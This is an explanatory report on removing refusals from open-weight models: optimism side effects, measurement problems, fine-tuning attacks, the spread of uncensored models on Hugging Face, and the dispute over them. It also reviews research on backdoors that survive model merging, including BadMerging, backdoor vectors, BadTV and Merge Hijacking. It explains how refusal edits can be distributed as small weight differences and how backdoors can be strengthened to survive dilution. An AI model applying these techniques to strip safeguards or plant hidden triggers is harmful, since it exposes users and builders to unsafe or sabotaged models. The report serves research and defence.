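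Fafuła compared one Gemma 4 model and one Qwen3 model with edited versions of each, both made and published by the same third party. No model refused the task even once, so the edits had no refusals to remove, and any difference between an original and its edited version was a side effect.

| Change after the edit | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
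| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the model's criticism of its own decision | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words expressing uncertainty, per 100 words of that criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Predictions made for one week only, the shortest option | −0.2 points | −42.0 points |

Both edited models were more optimistic than their originals. Each pair was tested on the same market, and the gap also appeared in weeks when share prices fell, so the mostly rising prices during the period can't explain it. Stated confidence rose in one edited model and fell in the other, though the change in Gemma was tiny. None of the models had any skill at the task. The edited Gemma model seemed to earn more only because it bet more heavily on rising prices, and it lost more in weeks when prices fell.

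The optimism result is the strongest, because Fafuła had predicted it in writing before collecting the data. Fafuła also made written predictions about low confidence and expressions of doubt. The first failed, and the result for the second is exploratory because Fafuła finalized the list of doubt words only after the run. General damage to the models seems unlikely to explain the results, since the Qwen model followed the format instructions exactly as well after editing as before, and the Gemma model did only slightly worse.

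It is less certain that removing refusal caused the shift. The person who edited the models has not fully published the procedure, and Fafuła did not test a random edit of the same size, a check that Shi and colleagues ran for refusal. The experiment also used only one task, in Polish, with the model playing one role, and is reported in a draft by one independent researcher.

Even so, the result matters for anyone who uses an edited model as an agent, a system that makes decisions and acts on them. They might assume the model differs from the original only in no longer refusing. If optimism can shift on a task unrelated to refusal, tests of the original model don't fully show how the edited one behaves, and neither do tests that only measure whether answers are correct. An over-optimistic agent might underestimate the chance that a plan will fail. Nobody has yet tested whether the shift has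 this effect.

### Compliance and useful answers

Measured refusal rates depend heavily on how replies are judged. In Young's 2025 comparison, searching for stock refusal phrases classified 72.2% of 900 replies as non-refusals, while a trained classifier put the figure at 95.7%. Most of the disagreement came from replies that gave a warning and then answered. A phrase list can also miss refusals. Shi and colleagues describe a model that refused a request about self-harm by expressing worry and suggesting where to find help, without using any of the usual phrases.

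In Young's 2026 study, a phrase list and WildGuard agreed less when judging edited models than when judging the originals. Their agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for the original models and 0.39 for the edited ones. No person checked which judge was right in that study or in the one by Shi and colleagues.

Even a perfect count of refusals would not measure how often a model gives harmful help. In the four larger pairs of Young's 2026 study, a second classifier rated only 75% of the non-refusals as harmful. About two thirds of the non-refusals from all the edited models reached the length limit, so the judges often rated only the beginning of an answer.

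A reply can be compliant and detailed but still wrong. Many judges score replies on willingness and detail, and can't determine whether the instructions would work. Young cites an experiment in which removing one direction raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but raised its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. Young also cites an experiment in which edited programming models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into code, but their success rate depended on model size.

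This is expected, because removing a direction from the weights deletes something the model computes and adds no facts or skills. A model that never learned how to do something still can't do it after the edit, although it may now guess confidently where it used to refuse. You can't tell from a refusal whether the model has the ability, because a model can refuse requests it couldn't have fulfilled.

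By the same reasoning, the edit is more serious in a capable model, where refusal may be all that prevents a user from getting knowledge the model already has. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) points out that pre-trained models contain broad knowledge relevant to many harmful tasks. The danger of removing refusal therefore depends mostly on what the original model could do, and can grow from one release to the next even if the edit stays the same.

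### Comparison with harmful fine-tuning

Fine-tuning removed safeguards before anyone published the refusal direction. Shi and colleagues summarise three studies that first appeared in 2023. Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of a developer-hosted model with ten specially designed examples. Yang and colleagues did the same to open models with a hundred malicious examples and an hour of computing. Lermen and colleagues cut Llama 2-Chat 70B's refusal rate to about 1% with an adapter that cost under $200.

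In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five that researchers had tried to harden against tampering. They used nine attacks, mostly forms of fine-tuning, and searched for the most damaging settings of each. An automatic judge scored replies from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of knowledge and reasoning.

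Under that condition, at least one attack raised every model's score above 0.74. Ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90, and in a smaller trial a 70-billion-parameter model reached 0.93. Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safeguards too. Llama 3 8B scored 0.35 on average after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after the malicious attacks.

Without the limit on lost ability, the search for the highest harmfulness score produced a version of Qwen3 8B whose accuracy on the knowledge test had fallen from 59% to 18%. That model would be a poor assistant for most purposes, including harmful ones, even though it looks like a successful attack by the harmfulness score alone.

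We can't tell from these results whether fine-tuning or removing a direction works better. Hossain and colleagues did not test removing a direction from the weights, and their score combines willingness to answer with the apparent quality of the answer. Young counted refusals, as did Shi and colleagues. Fine-tuning reduced a 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate to about 1% in 2023, and some direct edits of smaller models now reach similar levels, but the studies used different models, requests and judges.

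The difference in cost is clearer. Arditi and colleagues estimate that their method costs under $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model, compared with $200 for Lermen and colleagues' method. Few people who could pay $5 would find $200 prohibitive, so the saving probably matters less than not having to collect harmful data or run a training job. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* predicts that attackers will try such edits first for this reason.

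Unlike removing a direction, fine-tuning can teach a model something new. But attackers often use it only to remove refusals, according to the same paper. An attacker who wants a model to do something it never learned needs suitable training data and enough expertise to judge the results, and neither kind of attack supplies those.

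## How widely are models without safeguards shared, and what are they used for?

People who remove a model's refusals often upload the result to Hugging Face, where anyone can download it. The site listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report carried by WXXI News. Abliterated models outnumbered those that had lost their safeguards in other ways, according to the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, which NPR cites.

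### Counting the models

Each listing on Hugging Face is a repository, and many repositories contain copies of the same model. For the period from January 2024 to early March 2026, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models that someone had altered to stop them refusing requests, and 8,164 repackaged copies. Merged models and harmful training datasets brought the total to 12,360 repositories. A language model sorted them all in a single pass and no person checked its work, so the error rate is unknown.

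The same count shows the effect of automating the edit. Late in 2025, a developer released a tool that performs the whole edit with one command. People published about 89 new originals a month before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. Slightly more than half of those published after the release were made with the tool.

Other researchers got different totals because they counted different things. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched for words such as "uncensored" and "roleplay" and found 8,608 repositories by September 2025, though "roleplay" doesn't by itself mean that anyone removed a safeguard. Sokhansanj then gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the models, which complied with 80% on average, compared with 19% for five unmodified models. The labels therefore seem mostly accurate, although 20 models are a small sample.

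Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) reported 11,598 uncensored models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, but they included models that never had safeguards. The most popular model on their list, with over 19 million downloads, is the unedited base version of Mistral 7B. Neither their total nor their download figures can be compared with NPR's.

The 8,608 repositories made up about 0.4% of the more than 2 million models on Hugging Face when Sokhansanj collected the data.

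### What download counts show

The best-known download figure comes from a May 2026 investigation of the automated tool by the *Financial Times* and Alice, an AI security company. According to a summary by The Insider, a Russian news outlet, people had used the tool to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded over 13 million times in total. Both numbers come from the tool's developer, who has an interest in its popularity.

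The first number is hard to reconcile with the count by 10a Labs, whose monthly figures imply only about 800 originals from this tool by early March. 10a Labs may have missed some because not all model descriptions mention how the models were edited. The number may also have grown quickly in the spring, or the developer may have counted repackaged copies.

The second number, 13 million, counts downloads rather than people. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site's servers count requests only for certain files, so that a model split into many files isn't counted many times. But Hugging Face states elsewhere in its documentation that it does not remove repeat downloads by the same user. Sokhansanj points out that people may download a model again whenever they change computers or start a new cloud server. One person running automated tests could account for hundreds of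 downloads.

Download counts can also understate how much a model is used. Someone might download a model once and build a website around it that thousands of people use. The counts leave out copies shared through other sites or on hard drives, and Sokhansanj could not get figures for 837 of the repositories.

Comparisons between models are more informative, since the same errors affect both counts to some extent. The repositories in Sokhansanj's data had 43.1 million downloads in total, while a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Models without safeguards therefore make up a modest share of the demand for open models.

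### Copies and takedowns

Most repackaged copies are quantized, meaning each weight is stored with less precision so the model fits on a laptop. 10a Labs found that each original had 2.4 such copies on average, but originals from popular producers had many more. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one account's 192 originals. These copies are in other accounts, so they stay online if the original is deleted. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models on Hugging Face had spread to at least one of five other platforms.

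However, a few accounts do most of this copying. Three made 52% of the copies 10a Labs found, and the top 20 accounts in Sokhansanj's data supplied 86% of downloads. A platform would therefore disrupt the supply much more by removing those accounts than by pursuing individual authors. One of the three accounts has already disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs says these models persist elsewhere, but doesn't say how many.

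Whole models are also large, which makes them awkward to pass around without a dedicated host. The most common repository size in Sokhansanj's data was 15.8 gigabytes. The edit that removes refusal can be far smaller, because removing a single direction changes each weight matrix only by a rank-one difference. For a d-by-d matrix, a column and a row are enough to store it, so it takes 2d numbers instead of d². If d = 8,000:

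full matrix: 8,000 × 8,000 = 64,000,000 numbers

rank-one difference: 2 × 8,000 = 16,000 numbers

At two bytes per number, the matrix takes up 128 megabytes and the difference 32 kilobytes, which is 4,000 times smaller. An edit to 160 matrices of this size would need about 5 megabytes, roughly the size of a phone photo, whereas a complete model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes. Someone who has the original weights doesn't even need the row, because they can calculate it from the refusal direction, a list of 8,000 numbers.

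Few sites will distribute a 140-gigabyte model for free, but a 5-megabyte file fits in an email or a forum post. The recipient adds that file to the original model, which the developer still offers for download. If Hugging Face deleted every edited model, people could rebuild them this way. Preventing that would require removing the original models too, which would stop ordinary users from downloading them and still wouldn't affect the copies people already have.

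For now, people mostly share whole models, probably because these are ready to run. 10a Labs found that new applications increased when uncensored models became easier to install, several months before the automated tool increased the number of models. So takedowns could reduce casual use, since many people won't bother with an extra step, but they would do much less against someone determined. A weight difference also works only with the model it was made from, so each new release needs a new one, but this adds only a short delay. The tool's developer told the *Financial Times* that he had edited Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

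### Evidence of use

When someone runs a model on their own computer, its developer doesn't see their requests. Evidence of how people use these models therefore comes from published software, websites, forum posts and users' own descriptions.

Uses in published software are the easiest to count. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document processing 16% each. Another 92 were for sexual role-play or stories. The language model that sorted all 1,643 applications labelled 25% explicitly malicious and the rest ambiguous. The malicious category could include some legitimate security tools, because it covered anything designed for hacking, fraud or malware, as well as content that exploits the lack of safeguards. Publishing an application also doesn't mean that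 anyone uses it. These averaged about seven stars each, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, which suggests that most have few users.

Lin and colleagues also examined 188 AI applications in seven online directories and identified 52 that ran on uncensored models, by their broad definition. These applications offered erotic role-play, unrestricted chat, hacking help and malicious code, and one reportedly had over 14,000 active users. Some of the role-play that such models produced involved child sexual abuse. The researchers also found 32 relevant listings on three underground forums, where experienced users taught newcomers to build cheap alternatives to commercial criminal chatbots. The listings are better evidence of criminal interest than the GitHub figures, although they don't show that crimes followed.

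NPR's examples are anecdotal, as its report says. Several accounts on X said they had used abliterated models to make pornography. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack with explosives on a named American building. On a cybercrime forum, one user wanted an AI model's help with scam calls, and another suggested the automated tool. We don't know whether the chat room claim is true, which model that person used, or whether anyone acted on the forum advice.

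People can have ordinary reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Researchers who test new methods of safety training sometimes start with an edited model, because existing refusals would make it hard to tell what the new training did. Noam Schwartz, the head of Alice, told NPR such models help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, said police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks.

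A California startup also cites security work as the purpose of a commercial service it launched in September 2026. It sells access to an edited version of GLM-5.3, a large open model from Z.ai, through a web browser or a programming interface. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that the company seems to be trying to attract developers annoyed by excessive refusals. Many customers had complained that Anthropic's Fable 5 refused harmless requests about biology and cybersecurity. The startup says its models won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. According to SC Media, it offers customers a moderation layer for setting their own limits but has not yet introduced robust identity checks. Some security firms find such a product valuable for simulating attackers, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models themselves.

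A service like this lets people use a model too large for their own computers. Unlike a private copy, it has an operator who could keep records, block customers or receive a court order.

### The dispute over uncensored models

The developer of the automated tool told NPR that an AI model is an information-processing and retrieval system, much like a search engine. He called criminal use "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". He mainly objects that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable, which he said creates a stifling intellectual climate. He also argued that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. He is working to keep his tool available even if hosting platforms remove the models people make with it.

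Hunter worries less about the information in a model's answers than about the encouragement that comes with it. He said some abliterated models cheerfully respond with remarks like "Oh, what a great idea to create this bomb". An isolated person who hears this repeatedly might go further than they would alone. This concern applies even if the answers contain only public facts, so comparing the models to a search engine doesn't address it. But this is Hunter's impression of some models, and NPR cites no measurement of whether they encourage people more than the original models do when both provide help.

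Tech Against Terrorism, a counterterrorism organisation, develops a similar argument in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026). It says that a long conversation can resolve doubts, correct mistakes and make a plan feel serious, which critics overlook when they look for a single piece of information that turns a harmless person into a dangerous one. The organisation also graded models' answers against what a competent person could find online in a similar time. Of 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public information. Only two of the 27 had been stripped of their safeguards, so at least 13 of those 15 were ordinary models. This is evidence that models can offer more than a search engine, but it also means that some people could get this help without an edited model.

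The organisation has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, linked to more than 70 deaths. These cases concern AI in general, and the organisation does not say that any involved an edited model.

Sceptics argue that AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, and that terrorists have usually chosen cheap, simple and familiar technology. Tech Against Terrorism agrees with most of this but draws the opposite conclusion, because an edited model on a private computer is cheap and simple, requires no account, keeps no records for anyone else to inspect, and can't be withdrawn by a provider. That is a plausible reason to expect more misuse, though it doesn't show how much has happened.

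The two sides partly agree. Tech Against Terrorism defends open models because they give people privacy and let countries run capable systems under their own laws. But it wants model developers to build refusal so deeply into a model that removing it would destroy the abilities that make the model useful. The tool's developer would presumably object to that too, because the company that trained the model would still decide what it refuses.

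## Why do most backdoors fade when models are merged, and why do some survive?

A backdoor changes a model's output only when the input contains a trigger. Suppose someone trains a classifier to recognise road signs, but also to answer "stop sign" whenever a picture contains a certain small patch. The model labels an ordinary picture of a 120 km/h limit sign correctly. If someone sticks the patch on the sign, the model labels it a stop sign, and a car relying on the model might brake hard on a motorway. The patch is the trigger and "stop sign" is the target class. Tests on pictures without the patch won't reveal the backdoor.

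For image classifiers, the attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. The attacker also needs the model to classify ordinary images accurately.

Someone who controls a model's training can plant a backdoor fairly easily. In *BadMerging*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) planted four older kinds of backdoor in image classifiers, and each worked on at least 89% of triggered images. When they merged each backdoored model with five clean ones, most of the backdoors nearly disappeared.

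### How merging dilutes a backdoor

Let τₐ be the attacker's task vector and λₐ the coefficient that the builder gives it. With n benign task vectors in the merge,

merged weights = θ₀ + (λ₁τ₁ + … + λₙτₙ) + λₐτₐ

If λₐ is 1, the merged model handles triggered images much as the attacker's model does, because the benign models weren't trained on the trigger. Setting λₐ to 0 removes the attacker's contribution entirely. The builder chooses a value in between, usually a low one. In task arithmetic, 0.3 is common, and a plain average of ten models gives each a coefficient of 0.1.

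A classifier gives every label a score and picks the label with the highest one. Suppose "stop sign" needs 4 more points to win on a picture of a speed limit sign, and the trigger adds 6 points to its score in the attacker's own model. If the effect shrinks in proportion to the coefficient, the trigger adds 6λₐ points in the merged model.

| Coefficient | Points the trigger adds | Model's answer |
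|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | Stop sign |
| 0.7 | 4.2 | Stop sign |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | Speed limit |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | Speed limit |

The backdoor fails completely at any coefficient below two thirds. For example, a trigger that adds 1.8 points instead of the required 4 changes nothing that a user would notice.

This calculation assumes that the effect is linear in the coefficient. Pawlak and colleagues list a related assumption, that task vectors add up linearly, as a limitation of their work, and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that real CLIP models depart from it. Linearity in the coefficient still seems to be a fair approximation here. Zhang and colleagues plotted merged CLIP models' internal representations of triggered images. At a coefficient of 1, the representations formed a tight cluster that the model assigned to the target class. As the coefficient fell, each one moved gradually out of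 the cluster, towards where the image's real content would put it.

But the boundary around the target class is curved. Zhang and colleagues show an image that the model assigns to the target class at coefficients of 0 and 1 but not at 0.3, which could not happen if everything were linear.

The coefficient also scales down the useful part of each contributor's training, yet merged models keep most of their skills. One reason is that the original model already has some of each skill. In one of Zhang and colleagues' merges, the original CLIP model averaged 59% accuracy on the six tasks, and simple task arithmetic raised this to 77%. A backdoor has to start from almost nothing and overturn a correct answer. When all the models in a merge share a task, their useful training also adds up. Ten vectors at a coefficient of 0.1 together supply roughly the full shared skill, but only one of them carries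 the backdoor, which is added at a tenth of its original strength.

Zhang and colleagues tried five merging methods and two versions of the attacker's task, each with 100 categories of images. Three of the four older backdoors scored below 9% in every merge. The fourth scored between 3% and 28%, so the researchers slightly understate the range when they say that existing attacks stay under 20%. They suspect that this backdoor did better because its trigger had some effect on the model even without the attacker's weights.

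### A weakness in the base model

Merging dilutes only what the attacker adds. If a trigger already works on the base model, giving the attacker's vector a small coefficient won't remove the trigger's effect.

Pre-trained image models have weaknesses like this that nobody planted. Some patterns push very different images towards the same label. An attacker can look for these patterns in the public base model. Every model in the merge starts from that base, so the weakness may carry over to the merged model.

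In the toy example, suppose the trigger adds 5 points in the base model before any fine-tuning, and the attacker's training can add 6 more. The total in the merged model is then

5 + 6λₐ

which exceeds the required 4 points even when λₐ is zero. The builder's choice of coefficient no longer decides the outcome.

Zhang and colleagues' BadMerging attack uses a trigger that exploits a weakness in the base model, then trains the attacker's model to respond to it. In the merges where the older backdoors faded, BadMerging succeeded on 96.7% to 99.98% of triggered images. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed within about 0.2 points of a clean merge, so testing the merged model on ordinary images would not have revealed the backdoor.

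The attack needed both of its parts. Exploiting the base model's weakness without training in a backdoor succeeded on 11% to 52% of the images, and training in a backdoor without exploiting the weakness succeeded on at most 22%. Exploiting the weakness alone worked best with two merging methods that leave the merged model closer to the base model, as expected if the weakness comes from the base model.

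The attack still weakens slightly as more tasks are merged. With simple task arithmetic, its success rate was 100% with two tasks, 98% with six and 93% with eight. In the six-task merge, knowing all the benign task vectors would have raised the rate only from 98% to 100%, so an attacker gains little from knowing what else the builder will use.

BadMerging can also target a task that the attacker's model was never trained on. In one test, the attacker contributed a model for everyday objects and animals, and someone else contributed a clean one for road signs. The merged model labelled 93% to 99% of road signs carrying the trigger as stop signs, depending on the merging method. This works because CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each label. The contributors fine-tune only the part that processes images, so "stop sign" has the same representation in all their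 models, and an attacker can target it while training on any task.

These attacks on other people's tasks were less reliable. Against a larger CLIP model, they succeeded on 79% to 88% of images when the target was one type of car, while attacks on the attacker's own task succeeded on more than 94%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the larger model is inherently more robust. They also found that attacks succeeded less often on tasks with many similar labels, such as cars or speed limits.

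BadMerging assumed that the attacker could retrain every weight of the image encoder. In *LoBAM*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that training only a LoRA adapter cut BadMerging's success rate on the attacker's own task from 99% to between 47% and 59%. They raised it to over 98% in some tests by amplifying the malicious part of the weight change.

A backdoor that survives merging also has a legitimate use. Both Zhang and colleagues and Pawlak and colleagues note that a model's maker could plant a harmless one as a watermark, to check later whether someone had merged the model into another.

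### Backdoor vectors

The attacker's task vector mixes ordinary training with the backdoor. To separate them, Pawlak and colleagues train two models on the same task, one clean and one backdoored, and subtract:

backdoor vector = θ_backdoored − θ_clean

The attacker's task vector is then the clean model's task vector plus the backdoor vector. Substituting this into the merging formula gives

merged weights = (the merge with an honest contributor) + λₐ × (backdoor vector)

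so a builder who averages ten models gets the model they wanted plus a tenth of a backdoor vector. The researchers added increasing amounts of a backdoor vector to a clean model to see what it does. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed, while the attack success rate rose sharply, as it should if a backdoor has to cross a threshold.

The subtraction doesn't isolate the backdoor perfectly, because even two clean training runs on the same task end with different weights. Their task vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.55. A backdoor vector therefore contains some differences unrelated to the trigger.

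Pawlak and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of trigger. An inherent trigger exploits a weakness that the base model already has, as in BadMerging. An injected trigger is a fixed pattern that has no special effect until the attacker trains a model to respond to it, as in classic backdoors. When they tested both on merges of clean models only, the inherent triggers still worked and the injected ones did nothing. Strictly speaking, the inherent weakness is an ordinary flaw until an attacker trains a model to reinforce it, which makes it a backdoor.

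The backdoor vectors from different BadMerging attacks resembled each other, with average cosine similarities of 0.60 to 0.72, compared with 0.39 to 0.47 for the classic backdoor. Attacks that exploit the same base model apparently make similar changes. Adding one attack's vector often strengthened another attack, even when their triggers were in different parts of the image. Defenders might also be able to use this resemblance to weaken an unknown backdoor by subtracting a backdoor vector of their own.

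### One bad model among ten

In their main test, Pawlak and colleagues averaged one backdoored model with nine clean models trained on the same task. They ran the test on ImageNet100 and CIFAR100, which have 100 categories each, and averaged the results over five target classes.

| Attack in the one bad model | Success on ImageNet100 | Success on CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|
| Classic backdoor | 0.26% | 0.2% |
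| Classic backdoor, combined vector | 29.45% | 12.23% |
| BadMerging | 84.01% | 27.29% |
| BadMerging, combined vector | 99.99% | 97.21% |

The classic backdoor had completely disappeared. Its scores were about the same as those Zhang and colleagues measured in models with no backdoor, which also occasionally mistake an image for the target class.

Pawlak and colleagues developed the combined vectors by merging several backdoor vectors into one and keeping only the changes that the vectors agreed on. Averaging the vectors barely helped, giving 84.79% on ImageNet100 and 27.56% on CIFAR100 for BadMerging. Keeping an equally large random selection of changes gave 92.55% and 35.93%, so most of the gain on CIFAR100 came from choosing the changes that agreed. None of these attacks moved the merged model's ordinary accuracy by more than about 0.2 points.

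The combined classic backdoor matters because it doesn't rely on a weakness in the base model. With one bad model among ten, it worked on a minority of images. With one among six, where the coefficient was 0.2 instead of 0.1, it worked on every image, while the plain classic backdoor worked on at most 0.4%. The combined version lowered ordinary accuracy by about half a point, which a builder would probably attribute to chance.

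Repairing the base model's weaknesses would therefore not be enough to make merging safe. Dilution disables backdoors that weren't designed for merging, but an attacker who plans for it can train a backdoor strong enough to survive a fairly small merging coefficient.

### Why BadMerging scored 27% in one test and over 90% in another

BadMerging scored 27.29% on CIFAR100 when Pawlak and colleagues merged ten models for one task. Zhang and colleagues reported 96.7% to 99.5% on the same dataset, but they merged models for six different tasks, so the lower figure is not necessarily a failed replication.

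Pawlak and colleagues merged one backdoored model with five clean ones, using CIFAR100 as the attacker's task. The BadMerging attack succeeded on 34.94% of triggered images when the clean models were also trained on CIFAR100, and on 99.92% when they were trained on other tasks. The merging coefficient was 0.2 both times, so dilution of the attacker's vector can't explain the gap.

A better explanation is that clean training on a task partly repairs the base model's weakness on that task. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports this, although they ran it for another purpose. They merged clean models for five other tasks, none from the attacker, and the trigger fooled the merged model on 96% to 98% of CIFAR100 images. When the merge also included a clean CIFAR100 model, exploiting the same weakness worked on only 18% to 52% of images with the same merging methods. It worked on 0.45%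 of images when the clean CIFAR100 model was tested alone.

Models for unrelated tasks do not repair the weakness because task vectors for different tasks are nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity of 0.04 in these experiments. If every model in a merge is for a different task, only the attacker's model was trained on the attacker's task, so the weakness remains. If ten models for the same task are merged, the nine other models repair it.

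In the toy example, the weakness gave the trigger 5 points before any fine-tuning. Suppose nine clean models for the same task reduce this to 2. At a coefficient of 0.1, the attacker's training adds 0.6, and the total of 2.6 falls short of the 4 points needed. If the nine models were for unrelated tasks, the original 5 points would remain and the total would be 5.6.

The repair must be weaker on ImageNet100, where BadMerging still scored 84% among ten models. This fits another finding by Zhang and colleagues, that a clean ImageNet100 model remained vulnerable on 5.82% of images, about 13 times as many as the clean CIFAR100 model.

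This doesn't explain everything, because Zhang and colleagues also merged models for a single task, and BadMerging's success declined as they added models but stayed above 90%. The choice of target may be part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues' default target in CIFAR100 was the aquarium fish, while Pawlak and colleagues used the beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale, aquatic mammals that are easily confused. A trigger that pushes images towards "otter" probably also pushes them towards "seal", so it has to be stronger for the model to choose the intended label. Pawlak and colleagues' ImageNet100 targets were more varied and included a parrot and an electric ray. Neither group tested this explanation, and the 27% average on CIFAR100 had a standard deviation of 12 points, so the results varied considerably.

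The tasks that the other models in a merge were trained for can matter more than their number. Five clean models for other tasks gave almost no protection against BadMerging on CIFAR100, while five clean models for the same task stopped it about two thirds of the time.

### Backdoors that survive subtraction

An ordinary backdoor stops working if a user subtracts the task vector that carries it, for example to make a model forget a task. If the trigger raises the target class's score by 6 points when the vector is added, it lowers that score when the vector is subtracted.

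Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *BadTV*, built task vectors that carry a working backdoor whether they are added to a model or subtracted from it. They first tried to train a single backdoor to survive both operations, but the training failed. They then used two backdoors with different triggers. The attacker publishes a vector of the form τ_A − τ_B, where τ_A and τ_B are the task vectors of two models, each with one of the backdoors. Adding this vector to a model adds the first backdoor, and subtracting it adds the second, because subtraction gives −τ_A + τ_B.

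The two vectors could easily interfere with each other. Hsu and colleagues measured how similarly they changed a model's outputs and found them almost independent, with a correlation of −0.0065. This agrees with Li and colleagues' proof that task vectors combine well when their tasks are unrelated. When both backdoors had the same target class, the vectors were usually more correlated and the attack was less reliable.

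On a road-sign task, adding one such vector to a CLIP model gave 97.9% accuracy on ordinary images, and the first trigger worked on almost every image. Subtracting the vector, as a user might do to make the model forget road signs, reduced accuracy to 5.7%, but the second trigger then worked on every image. Hsu and colleagues also found success rates above 90% for both adding and subtracting with most of the other datasets and kinds of backdoor they tried.

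Those results come from applying one vector to an otherwise unchanged base model. Backdoors were diluted again when the model already contained other tasks. With three benign tasks, the success rates of two of the weaker kinds of backdoor fell to between 12% and 14% in one test. With seven, success rates dropped substantially in most of the tests. Reducing the coefficient to 0.2 also weakened the attack considerably.

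Hsu and colleagues argue that users have little reason to protect themselves this way. A coefficient of 0.2 also made the model much worse at the task the user wanted to add, and combining more than four benign tasks at a high coefficient damaged them even without an attack. Their argument is fair for merges of different tasks, where each vector has to supply a skill by itself, but it doesn't apply to merges of models for the same task. In the ten-model merge by Pawlak and colleagues, each vector had a coefficient of only 0.1, and the clean merged model still classified 89.7% of CIFAR100 images correctly.

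## Does the backdoor threat carry over to language models?

A backdoor that survives merging in an image classifier might fail in a language model, because a classifier picks one label from a fixed list while a language model writes its answer one word fragment at a time. Language models also have trained refusals, which merging can weaken even without an attack.

### Losing refusals by accident

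Hammoud and colleagues (2024) studied the accidental case in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*. They evaluated several popular merging methods on language models and found that the methods pass on unsafe behaviour along with expertise. For example, merging a chat model with a medical model that rarely refuses anything could produce a model that has more medical knowledge but also answers more harmful requests.

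Dilution is probably part of the reason, because it weakens a safeguard in the same way as a backdoor. Suppose the medical model comes from the same base model and had no refusal training. Averaging the two gives

merged weights = θ₀ + ½τ_useful + ½τ_safety + ½τ_medical

so the safety delta has half its original strength. If the builder averages the chat model with three such specialists, it has a quarter.

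*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tests blends of a chat model with its own base model, in proportions from 10% to 90%. With Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, safety scores on a toxicity test fell as the base model's share grew, then levelled off near the base model's own, at roughly 43% to 60%. Scores on a hazardous-knowledge test barely changed.

The paper argues that these merges add no new risk because the base model is already public and each merged model is at least as safe as the base. The first point is fair if the worry is deliberate misuse, but it doesn't help a builder who expected the merged model to refuse as reliably as the chat model did. The second point is doubtful because a merged model may follow instructions better than the base model and so give more usable answers to harmful requests.

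Hammoud and colleagues proposed generating artificial safety questions alongside questions about the specialist subject, then using both sets to tune the merge, so that safe behaviour is one of the skills it has to preserve. Later methods also aim to preserve safety. Song and Zheng describe SafeMERGE, which merges only selected layers, and *AlignMerge* (2025) constrains the merged model to stay close to a safety-trained one. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that merging a fine-tuned model with its own earlier version restores some of the safety lost in fine-tuning.

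A builder can find an accidental loss of refusals by asking the merged model harmful questions, but the same test would miss a backdoor that needs a trigger.

### Merge Hijacking

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Merge Hijacking*, presented what they called the first backdoor attack on merged language models. They tested it on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B. In the main test, they merged one backdoored model with two clean ones. Each of the three was trained for a different task: deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, whether a passage answers a question, or whether a post is hate speech. If the input contained the trigger, the merged model was supposed to ignore the task and output one fixed word.

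It did so on more than 90% of triggered inputs, with all three base models and all four merging methods. With Llama 3 and simple task arithmetic, the rate was 100%. The backdoor worked on all three tasks, although the attacker's model was advertised for only one of them. A classic backdoor worked every time before merging and never afterwards, which matches the results from image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues' BadMerging technique didn't produce a working backdoor even before merging. Yuan and colleagues think this is because it was designed for a different kind of network.

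The attacker's model scored 80.8% on its own task, the same as a clean model, so a builder who tested it would have noticed nothing wrong. After merging, accuracy on that task was 74.4%, compared with 77.8% in a clean merge. Accuracy on the other two tasks was within one percentage point of the clean merge.

The attack's success rate stayed at 100% as the number of merged tasks rose from two to six. It was still high when the attacker's model made up a fifth of the merge, but fell at lower shares. Success rates ranged from 53% to 100% depending on the kind of trigger. Yuan and colleagues report that the attack also worked on mathematics and programming tasks, and in merges with models that others had published, including one from Nvidia.

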